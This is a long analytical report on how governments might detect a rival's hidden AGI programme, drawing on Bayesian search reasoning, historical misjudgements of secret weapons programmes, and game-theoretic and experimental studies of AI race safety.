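China is building a military complex southwest of Beijing, often called Beijing Military City. It covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and there are signs of underground construction. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, argues that it could conceal a data centre for a secret AGI programme. He notes that the site has plenty of space and an obvious reason for heavy security. A nearby lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat.

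He calls this only a possibility. He found "no public evidence of large-scale AI computing facilities" there, and he describes his review as preliminary and non-specialist. The complex may simply be a new command centre. According to Grey Dynamics' *China's Military Ambition Seen in World's Largest Command Center*, military experts expect it to replace the Chinese armed forces' existing one in the Western Hills.

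This evidence fits a wartime command centre almost as well as a hidden AI project, because a command centre would also be large, heavily guarded and partly underground. If a site hiding an AI project had a 90% chance of showing these features and a command centre had an 80% chance, someone who had put the probability of a hidden project there at 5% should raise it to only 5.6%. Evidence of far more power and cooling than a command centre needs would be much more informative, as would records of AI chips going to the site.

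Webster adds that China would try to hide the evidence if it had such a programme. That is true, but it makes his idea hard to disprove. If finding nothing could never count against a hidden project, a worried government could not reassure itself by searching.

### What one alarm is worth

A careful search that finds nothing should reduce suspicion, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. In a hypothetical case, a government believes before searching that there is a 5% chance its rival has a hidden project. The search has a 70% chance of raising an alarm if the project exists and a 5% chance if it does not.

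In 10,000 hypothetical situations like this, 500 involve a hidden project, and the search finds 350 of those and misses 150. The other 9,500 involve no hidden project, but the search raises a false alarm in 475 of them and correctly finds nothing in 9,025.

P(project | alarm) = 350 ÷ (350 + 475) ≈ 42%

P(project | silence) = 150 ÷ (150 + 9,025) ≈ 1.6%

In this example, the search is right 70% of the time when there is a hidden project and 95% of the time when there isn't. If it raises no alarm, the probability of a hidden project falls by two-thirds. An alarm raises that probability more than eightfold but is still more likely to be false than true, because hidden projects are so rare that a 5% error rate among the many cases without one produces more alarms than the few real projects do.

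The probability that an undeclared project exists after an alarm depends heavily on how likely the government thought it was beforehand. An alarm that raises a starting probability of 1% to only 12% would raise one of 30% to 86%. Two officials with different starting estimates can therefore read the same report and disagree about whether it calls for a second look or an emergency meeting, without either of them making a mistake.

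The 5% false-alarm rate in the example applies to the whole search and would be difficult to achieve. If analysts examined 1,000 suspicious buildings separately, each check would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.005% to keep the total at 5%. In practice, they would use satellite images to list candidates and other methods to rule out most of them.

### What a second method adds

Suppose the government then uses a second method that is equally accurate and whose errors are independent of the first's. If both methods raise an alarm, the probability of a hidden project rises from 42% to 91%. If neither does, the probability falls to 0.5%. If they disagree, it is about 19%, still well above the 5% the government started with. Wasil and colleagues compare this approach to slices of Swiss cheese, where the solid part of one slice covers the holes in another.

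Combining two methods helps less if both miss the same projects. Two independent searches, each with a 70% detection rate, would together find 91% of hidden projects. Suppose instead that 20% of hidden projects are too deep underground for either method to detect, but each method still finds 70% of all projects because it detects more of the rest. Together they would then find only 79%. If neither detects anything, the probability that there is a hidden project is 1.2%, more than twice what it would be if their errors were independent. Adding more methods that also miss the deep projects could not raise the detection rate above 80%.

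Shared false alarms weaken the evidence even more. A large command centre with its own power supply might look suspicious in both photographs and infrared images. If an innocent site that triggers one method has a 50% chance of triggering the other, two alarms imply about a 51% probability of a project, not the 91% a government would calculate if it treated the alarms as independent.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification that they describe as largely independent. Three rely on AI chips, one through built-in security features and two through attached devices. The others are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Some of these layers could fail together, however. The three chip-based layers would have trouble with any chip that never received the right equipment. Whistleblowing, interviews and any intelligence work that relied on informants all need someone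 willing to talk, so a small and loyal staff could defeat them. A government would therefore learn more by combining chip records, infrared images and informants than by using three kinds of satellite picture.

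## How states have misjudged rivals' secret weapons programmes

Governments have searched for rivals' secret weapons programmes since the Second World War and have often badly misjudged them. American analysts once expected the Soviet Union to have at least 35 times as many long-range missiles as it did. Western governments also failed for years to grasp the size of a Soviet biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The table sets out seven well-known cases.

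| Case | What outsiders believed | What was true | How long the error lasted | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic project | Germany might be ahead of the United States | A small research programme, with no serious attempt at a bomb | About two years, to November 1944 | A team that followed the Allied armies into Europe |
| Manhattan Project | Its secrets were mostly safe | Soviet spies had the bomb's design | About four years, to 1949 | Decoded Soviet cables and a confession |
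| First Soviet atomic test | Most likely in mid-1953 | 29 August 1949 | About three years, to September 1949 | Radioactive dust |
| Soviet long-range missiles | 140–200 launchers by mid-1961 | About four | Nearly four years, to September 1961 | Satellites and a spy |
| Soviet biological weapons | Some treaty violations, of uncertain size | A vast programme | About 15 years, to 1989 | Defectors |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | Little progress | A large secret effort using several methods | Most of the 1980s, to mid-1991 | A defector and inspectors |
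| Iraq in 2003 | Chemical and biological stockpiles and a revived nuclear programme | None of these | About two years for the nuclear programme, over ten for chemical weapons | A search after the invasion |

### The German atomic project

Fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. German chemists had split the uranium atom in 1938, and many scientists believed Germany might be as much as two years ahead, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the plutonium research in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943. Compton had no intelligence about German work and assumed that German scientists would do what his own would do. His warning helped his case for speeding up the American project.

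The Atomic Heritage Foundation notes that by the end of that year the Germans had decided a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they never built the industry needed for one. British intelligence, which had an informant in German scientific publishing, concluded by the end of 1943 that the work was making no progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the British evidence too indirect to rely on. He wanted proof from the Alsos mission, a group of scientists and intelligence officers who followed Allied troops into Europe. In November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from captured papers, laboratories and interviews that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves still waited for full confirmation until the following spring.

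In *The Principal Uncertainty*, Houghton (2013) calls this effort a success and credits Groves, who had brought all American atomic intelligence under his control. But the Americans got their answer about two years after the German decision and a year after the British got theirs.

### The Manhattan Project and the first Soviet bomb

The United States kept the Manhattan Project largely secret from Germany. In 1945 the British secretly recorded captured German physicists, who could recall only scraps of news from 1940, before the project had really begun. One of them, Werner Heisenberg, remembered an official asking him about a rumoured American threat to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) concludes from these conversations that the Germans had no specific intelligence about the project.

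Groves also hid the project from the American public and almost all of Congress, partly because he feared that legislators would cut off its enormous budget. The Soviet Union still obtained the design of the plutonium bomb from two physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall. They supplied it separately, which reassured Soviet scientists that it was not an American trick. Altogether, spies handed over about 10,000 pages of technical material, although fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees were spies. Most of the spies acted out of political conviction. Burr (2009) estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

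American analysts did not know how much Soviet spies had taken when they forecast the first Soviet atomic test. In October 1946 they expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. A CIA memorandum of July 1948, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. Steury (2005) observes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that further analysis made the forecasts more precise but less accurate. The analysts repeated the 1953 date five days before the Soviet test and again three weeks after it.

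Western analysts' main mistake was to assume that the uranium they knew about limited the Soviet nuclear programme. Britain and the United States had bought up most of the world's high-grade ore, and pre-war geological surveys showed little in the Soviet Union. But by 1946 the Soviet Union was mining usable deposits in the Urals that the analysts did not know existed. Anyone who tries to put an upper limit on a hidden AI project by counting its chips could make the same mistake.

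Analysts had a strong clue to the scale of the Soviet atomic programme. An informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. So much calcium of that purity had no plausible use except to extract uranium metal from ore, and there was enough to produce as much as 60 tons of uranium a month. Shipping papers and wartime aerial photographs supported the informant's report. The analysts nevertheless dismissed the implied programme as too large for the known ore reserves, when they could have concluded that their estimate of the reserves was too low. A 1949 estimate held by the National Security Archive also mentions signs of a finished plutonium plant, but suggests that the Soviets might have built it before they had any material to process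 there.

Houghton also blames organisation. After the war the United States broke up Groves's intelligence unit and scattered its work among several agencies. Because forecasts put the first Soviet bomb years away, nobody hurried to rebuild the unit, and the resulting poor intelligence led to further reassuring forecasts.

The forecast was wrong by almost four years, but fallout revealed the Soviet test in less than a month. On 3 September 1949, five days after the test, an American aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust in its filters. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and all 111 before it had natural causes such as earthquakes. Those false alarms did little harm because scientists could check each one. This time several laboratories examined samples from further flights and from rainwater, and President Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September.

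### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American analysts then made the opposite mistake. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) gives their successive estimates:

| Date of estimate | Estimated Soviet force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
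| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers in operation |

The Soviet Union only ever deployed four first-generation missiles, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website. The forecast of February 1960 was therefore 35 to 50 times too high, and even the corrected figure was too high. All the American agencies had agreed that more than 200 was unlikely, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, but the true number was far below the bottom of their range.

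The analysts knew the missile quite well because they could monitor its test flights. A CIA briefing note drafted in February 1961 contrasts this firm knowledge with the fragmentary evidence on production and deployment, for which the analysts would have preferred to give no numbers. Defence planners needed numbers, so the analysts based their estimates on what they thought Soviet leaders would want to build. A rival's AI might present the same difficulty, since knowing a model's abilities doesn't tell you how many copies the rival can run.

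Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's boasts of mass production encouraged the US overestimate of Soviet missile numbers, and so did self-interest within the US military. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird) points out that the US Air Force, which had the most to gain from a large Soviet threat, gave the highest estimate, about 200 missiles by mid-1961. The Army and Navy expected about 50, which was still more than ten times too high, so self-interest can't explain the whole error.

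The analysts also refused to treat the lack of evidence for deployed missiles as a sign that none had been deployed. This was defensible while they could see little of the country. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 launch sites were scattered at random. Photographs covering 5% of the possible locations would miss every site about 21% of the time, but at 10% coverage this would fall to about 4%. Finding no sites should therefore count as stronger evidence of their absence as coverage grows. In April 1960 a group of specialists concluded that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational site, yet the official estimates stayed high for another year.

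At the height of the controversy over the missile gap, President Eisenhower suspended U-2 spy plane flights for sixteen months, under pressure from Soviet protests and from officials who hoped for arms control. Satellites eventually made the search possible. The first successful one, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that only a few missiles were operational. By September most of the agencies agreed, but the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* records that the Air Force still thought about 50 launchers likely. The United States was by then ahead of the Soviet Union in missiles.

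### Biological weapons under a treaty that banned them

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and expanded its biological weapons programme at about the same time. The treaty, which came into force in 1975, bans developing and stockpiling such weapons but provides for no routine inspections. Much of the Soviet programme operated through Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. Its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

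Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union was developing biological weapons in violation of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The true scale of the weapons programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989. He had directed an institute of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation that ran much of the programme. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, defected in 1992. That same year Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the work had continued in violation of the treaty.

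Of the seven cases, this one most resembles a hidden AI project under an agreement. The same fermenters can make vaccines or weapons, so outsiders who could see the buildings still didn't know what went on inside. A data centre can similarly serve customers or train a forbidden model.

### Iraq before 1991 and in 2003

After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. One method used calutrons, which separate isotopes with large magnets. The United States had used them in the Manhattan Project and then abandoned them as inefficient, and Western analysts did not expect anyone to revive them. International inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear site without discovering the programme. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American-led coalition had two nuclear sites on its target list, but inspectors later identified more than twenty.

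Saddam Hussein first tried to hide Iraq's entire nuclear programme from inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War, according to SourceWatch's *Iraq Survey Group*. A defector told the West about the calutrons, machines for enriching uranium, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying them away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

This experience taught American analysts that Iraq could hide a great deal, and it influenced their judgments of the country over the next decade, according to a presidential commission's findings reported by the Sun Journal. But the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, later concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq could not easily prove this because there had been no witnesses. UN inspectors made considerable progress between 1991 and 1998 but could not verify Iraq's claim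 to have destroyed everything, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). Iraq's refusal to cooperate fully made the claim harder to believe.

The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that until 2002 American intelligence had a broadly accurate picture of Iraq's nuclear and missile programmes but overestimated its chemical and biological weapons. In 2002 American analysts also wrongly concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Much of the evidence for biological weapons came from one defector, codenamed Curveball, whom officials believed despite signs that he was making things up.

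In early March 2003 international nuclear inspectors, who had returned to Iraq the previous November, reported finding no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded later that month. Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group, told the Senate in October 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its stockpiles after the 1991 war, according to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*. The UN had destroyed the last biological weapons plant in 1996, according to RFE/RL. The presidential WMD Commission called the intelligence agencies "dead wrong" on almost all their pre-war judgements, Arms Control Today's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence* reported. It found that they had been right about little except Iraq's long-range missiles.

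### Decisions and methods that outsiders missed

In all three overestimates, outsiders missed a decision to hold back. Germany chose in 1942 not to pursue an atomic bomb. The CIA later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few first-generation missiles and wait for better ones. Iraq gave up its weapons in 1991. Restraint leaves little visible evidence, so rivals might not realise that a government had quietly slowed its AI project.

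When states underestimated a rival's secret weapons programme, the rival had usually used methods that analysts had ruled out or could not observe. The Soviet Union built its bomb with poor ore and stolen designs, and Iraq tried to enrich uranium with obsolete technology. The Soviet Union also hid its biological weapons programme behind civilian work. A government could make the same mistake if it assumes a rival must develop advanced AI by the same methods it uses itself.

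Insiders did much to correct these errors, but analysts had trouble telling good informants from bad ones. They discounted the Bitterfeld informant's report, which they could check in several ways, but accepted Curveball's story without being able to check it. In both cases they preferred the account that fitted what they already believed.

Secrecy from the public is also a poor guide to secrecy from rivals. Soviet intelligence knew more about the Manhattan Project than most members of Congress did. An AI company could likewise keep a model secret from its customers while a foreign government reads the company's research notes.

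### What the errors did to policy

Overestimates of rivals' weapons programmes have led governments to build weapons or go to war. Fear of a German bomb helped turn American atomic research into a crash programme in 1942, just as the Germans were giving up on building one. After Sputnik, the United States simultaneously started or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programmes. The belief that Iraq had forbidden weapons was the main public justification for the 2003 invasion.

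Governments that underestimated a rival's programme were complacent at first, then alarmed when they discovered it. Stalin had kept his bomb project secret partly to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own. The discovery of the Soviet project helped prompt NSC 68, an American policy paper of April 1950 that called for a huge increase in military spending. Burr notes that the bomb also made Stalin more willing to support North Korea's invasion of the South. The discovery of Iraq's enrichment programme led the International Atomic Energy Agency to seek wider inspection powers.

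### How far the comparison with AI goes

Seven cases can't show how often intelligence is wrong, or whether it overestimates rivals more often than it underestimates them. Historians study famous failures more than routine successes, such as the accurate count of operational Soviet ICBMs that the CIA claimed to have kept after 1961. The cases also come mostly from American and British records, which are easier to consult than Soviet or Chinese ones.

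The table omits programmes that nobody ever found, which may include some that states closed before anyone noticed. Because every underestimate in the table ended in discovery, the typical hidden programme may have lasted longer than the ones listed.

An atomic test scatters dust that aircraft can collect thousands of kilometres away, but an AI project leaves no comparable trace when it finishes training a model. However, AI companies sell products, publish results and recruit from one another, so their rivals learn far more about them than the Soviet Union's rivals learned about its weapons laboratories. Commercial offices are also easier for spies to enter than a military site like Los Alamos.

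The difference in speed may matter most. The shortest errors in the table lasted about two years, while the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly four to eight months. A mistake that took two years to correct would last at least three times as long as that lead. During a fast takeoff, even the month scientists needed to confirm the first Soviet test could be too long.

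## Whether knowing more about rivals makes developers more careful

Accurate information about rivals would not necessarily make an AI race safer. In the best-known mathematical model of such a race, teams that know one another's capabilities run a greater risk of disaster than teams that know nothing. Governments that misjudged their rivals' weapons programmes, however, would probably have decided better with accurate information.

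### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

score = *c* − *s*

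and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.

If a team wins without causing a disaster, it gets a payoff of 1 and the other teams get 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A disaster gives everyone 0. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success to be as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is small, a weak team can often overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions.

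Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. With two teams it depends on what they know:

| What the teams know | Safety level of the winner |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | μ ÷ (2 × *e*) |
| Only their own capability | *c* ÷ (1 + *e*) |
| Both capabilities | gap in capability ÷ *e* |

When capabilities are known, the leader can be as safe as gap ÷ *e* without provoking a challenge, and a result above 1 means complete safety. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the weaker team has to cut its own safety to just below *s* minus the gap, which is also its expected payoff if it wins. If it holds back, it expects (1 − *e*) × *s*. It therefore gains by overtaking only if *e* × *s* is greater than the gap.

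Suppose two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) compete with μ = 2, and the leader's capability is 1.2. If the leader knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.6 and runs a 40% risk of disaster, whatever its rival's capability. If it learns that its rival's capability is 1.1, it cuts its safety to 0.1, and the risk rises to 90%. If it learns that the rival's capability is only 0.2, it can be completely safe.

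Information therefore makes some races safer and others more dangerous. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these average risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability μ | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
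| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Public knowledge is usually worse than private knowledge because close races are common. Under private knowledge, a team knows only its own capability and takes risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. Under public knowledge, a team knows both capabilities and takes risks whenever the two are close, even if both are strong. With μ = 10 and *e* = 1, the teams are close enough to cut corners under public knowledge 19% of the time, but both are weak enough to do so under private knowledge only 4% of the time.

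The order reverses when enmity is moderate and ability matters little. At *e* = 0.5, public knowledge is safer as long as μ is below about 1.7. Adding competitors generally increases the risk. With five bitter enemies and μ = 4, the three risks are 20%, 33% and 45%.

In every row, the safest case is the one where developers know neither their own capability nor their rivals', but AI companies can no longer choose that ignorance. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this condition, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. A company that has been testing its own internal models for months knows much more than that. For today's developers, the useful comparison is between knowing only their own capability and knowing their rivals' as well.

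The model also assumes that a team without information about its rival's capability still knows the true range of possibilities, so its beliefs aren't biased. The Americans who expected hundreds of Soviet missiles, however, overestimated their rival. If the leader in the example wrongly believes that a rival at 0.2 is at 1.1, it will accept a 90% risk of disaster in a race it could have won with complete safety. Learning the truth would make it much more careful. So whether disclosure helps depends partly on what rivals would otherwise believe.

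### When openness helps

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, so even a tiny advantage is worth a large sacrifice of safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states choose their safety as before, but a state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*))

where exp is the exponential function and *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. With an advantage of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6 and 98% if *m* is 20.

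The model's main result is that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive and enmity is high. In an illustration with *e* = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public knowledge is safer when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. When luck matters more, two closely matched states gain little by cutting corners, and if they can see how close they are, both quickly become more careful. A weak state that can't see its rival keeps cutting corners because it doesn't know it is too far behind for the risk to be worthwhile.

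Openness may add little danger even in very decisive races. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model, whose formulas give a risk of about 49% at these settings whether capabilities are public or private. Openness therefore adds danger only at finite values of *m* above 6.

Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much an extra year of effort would gain. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough that the United States could forecast fairly well when it would have a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this made the race more decisive and safety less of a priority. An AI race could change the same way if a small lead began to compound. Publishing capabilities might then calm competitors in the early years but frighten them near a takeoff.

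The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues use to illustrate their model are less convincing. They contrast the space race, where the Soviet lead was public and small, with South Africa's secret nuclear programme, which did not start a race. But South Africa had no close competitor trying to build the same weapon. They also argue that the Soviet Union could have prevented a dangerous missile race by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. That is plausible, but the danger in that case was a larger arsenal, while the model concerns accidents caused by poor precautions.

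Both models also leave out much of the danger by counting only the winner's precautions. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count too, both states became less careful, because each bore the full burden of its own precautions but got only part of the benefit. This version is closer to the AI industry, where several companies test and use powerful models at the same time.

A wide gap between rivals doesn't always reduce the risk either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a technology before learning to control its risks. In the model, a state that is behind holds back until it catches up if it is only moderately hostile or not very capable. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in earlier work by Stafford and co-authors, a larger gap increased the risk when enmity was high. Learning that it is far behind could therefore lead a moderately hostile state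 to give up but a desperate one to take more risks.

### When self-interest favours a pause

Governments can also choose between racing and pausing. In a May 2026 preprint, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues ask when two self-interested states would each prefer a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, a state that races and wins faces a 15% risk of catastrophe, while pausing removes the risk but slows a state down. The key variable is *C*, the harm from losing control of a superintelligence, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. Unlike the 2013 model, theirs allows a catastrophe to be much worse than defeat.

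The formulas give two thresholds for evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race. Above the lower threshold, a state pauses if its rival does, and above the higher one, it pauses even if the rival races.

| Technological uncertainty σ | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| 0.2 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |

Doubling the uncertainty makes a pause much easier to sustain, because a state that is less sure of winning gives up less by slowing down. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one side always wins, and σ plays the same role as 1 ÷ *m* in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. The table therefore shows what happens when luck matters more, but not what happens if nobody succeeds.

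Between the two thresholds, both states would rather pause together than race together, but each will pause only if it trusts the other to do so. Evenly matched states are in this position when *C* is 2 and σ is 0.1. If one state is instead ahead by 0.2 in capability, the leader prefers to pause whatever its rival does, while the laggard prefers to race even if the leader pauses. The laggard would join the pause only if *C* were above about 3.6.

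At this cost, learning that the race is level would help an agreement, although it is the worst news a leader can get in the 2013 model. Roussel and colleagues don't model uncertainty about the gap, but they conjecture that it would make a moratorium easier to sustain. Their own thresholds make this doubtful, because a state unsure of the gap might agree to a pause that it would reject if it knew it was behind, or reject one that it would accept if it knew it was level.

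### What people did in an experimental race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a simple race on people recruited online. Participants played in pairs, each running an imaginary company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won 100 units, or the two shared the prize if they tied.

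A winner that had chosen Unsafe could lose everything it had earned. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner that chose Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60% maximum had a 30% chance of losing everything. Losers kept what they had earned.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The data did not support their prediction that people would play more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, or their prediction that players' general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, would influence their choices.

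They then looked for other patterns and found that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round. This could reflect retaliation or a fear of being left behind, and the experiment can't separate the two.

The effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step further ahead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. But this effect was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when Fernández Domingos and Han excluded first-round choices. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. The researchers found both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

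Every player in the experiment could see the opponent's progress and previous choice, so the experiment doesn't test whether this information makes a race more dangerous. It does suggest that people who can see both respond more consistently to a rival's previous choice than to how far ahead the rival is.

### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and 73% to 83% for Google's three Gemini models.

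The models responded differently to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20% of its decisions when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as a keen risk-taker, it instead chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). GPT-5.4-nano, without such a description, chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in every position.

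A model can also play plausibly without understanding the state of the game. Pham and colleagues separately tested an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules and the state of play. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models, so the results don't show how well those models understood their positions.

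Neither experiment shows much about states. The players were individuals or language models making quick choices for small or imaginary rewards, while a government has advisers, rival agencies, laws and voters. Players could also see their rival's exact position, which no real project can. An unsafe choice risked only the player's own winnings, so the game left out the risk of shared disaster that makes an AI race frightening. The results mainly suggest that a competitive game can produce unsafe choices even among people who don't especially like risk.

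The Manhattan Project shows why a real programme might respond differently. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". Emery-Xu and colleagues cite this as a sign of how much uncertainty about Germany mattered. But they also note Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. Learning that a rival is less of a threat may not slow a large programme once budgets and careers depend on it.

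### What a rival can do and what it is doing

The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues varies only what teams know about *capability* (what a rival could build, and how soon). Teams in the model cannot check a rival's *conduct* (what precautions it is taking and whether it is keeping its promises) or make binding promises about their own precautions. The 2013 result therefore conflicts much less than it seems to with calls for more transparency, such as Sarah Kreps's argument that a faster race might be safer if it were also more open.

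A small extension of the model shows how such checks could help. Suppose *e* is 0.5 and two teams know that their capabilities are 1.2 and 1.1. Without an agreement, the leader's safety is 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80%, and the expected payoffs are 0.2 for the leader and 0.1 for its rival. If both teams instead promise complete safety and keep the promise, the leader still wins, the risk of disaster falls to zero, and the payoffs rise to 1 and 0.5.

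The rival could cheat by cutting its safety to just under 0.9, which would win it the race and a payoff of about 0.9. If the leader notices in time, the leader goes back to a safety level of 0.2 and the rival gets only 0.1. With a 50% chance of being caught, cheating is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, the same as keeping the promise, so the rival will cheat if the chance is below 50%. Fudenberg and Koh have modelled how long such detection can take before an agreement breaks down.

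For other values of *e*, the rival keeps its promise if the chance of catching a breach in time is greater than *e*, as long as the gap is smaller than *e*. Below that limit, the exact size of the gap doesn't matter, so in this simple case the leader needs to know that its rival is keeping the promise but not exactly how close the rival is.

Bitter enemies are harder to hold to an agreement. At *e* = 1, the rival gets nothing if the leader wins, however safely, so the leader can't threaten it with anything worse. Sharing the gains could change that. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the 2013 model a pledge by every company to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. If companies that see each other's victory as a disaster pledge half, and see the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, their effective enmity falls from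 1 to 0.625. A 63% chance of catching a breach would then be enough to hold them to an agreement.

Bova and colleagues also find that companies rarely want to abandon such a pledge after learning one another's capabilities. This weakens the argument for secrecy, because knowledge that would otherwise make a race more dangerous may do little harm when companies have made a pledge. But a company that had just built the world's most powerful AI might be able to defy the courts meant to enforce its pledge. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a different bargain, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side would need to see that the other was doing its part.

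Secrecy about capability may make agreements harder to reach. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might keep their knowledge private when enmity is high, but add in a footnote that this can make trust harder to build. A government is unlikely to accept assurances about precautions from a rival that hides everything else.

In practice, developers can't completely separate information about how careful they are from information about how capable their models are. An inspector who checks whether a company tested a model properly will usually learn how good the model is. The company could let an independent assessor see everything but publish only whether the company had kept its commitments. OpenAI did roughly the opposite with its log-perplexity figures, which let rivals see how strong its models were but not how carefully it was using them.

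## When fear of a rival leads to sabotage or attack

A government that expects to lose the AI race can try to slow its rival instead of speeding up its own work. It could corrupt the rival's models, cut the power to a data centre or bomb it. Theorists of war have explained how states that would both prefer peace can come to attack each other, for example because they fear an imminent attack or because they fear decline. Hidden projects make both fears worse, though they also make an attack less likely to work.

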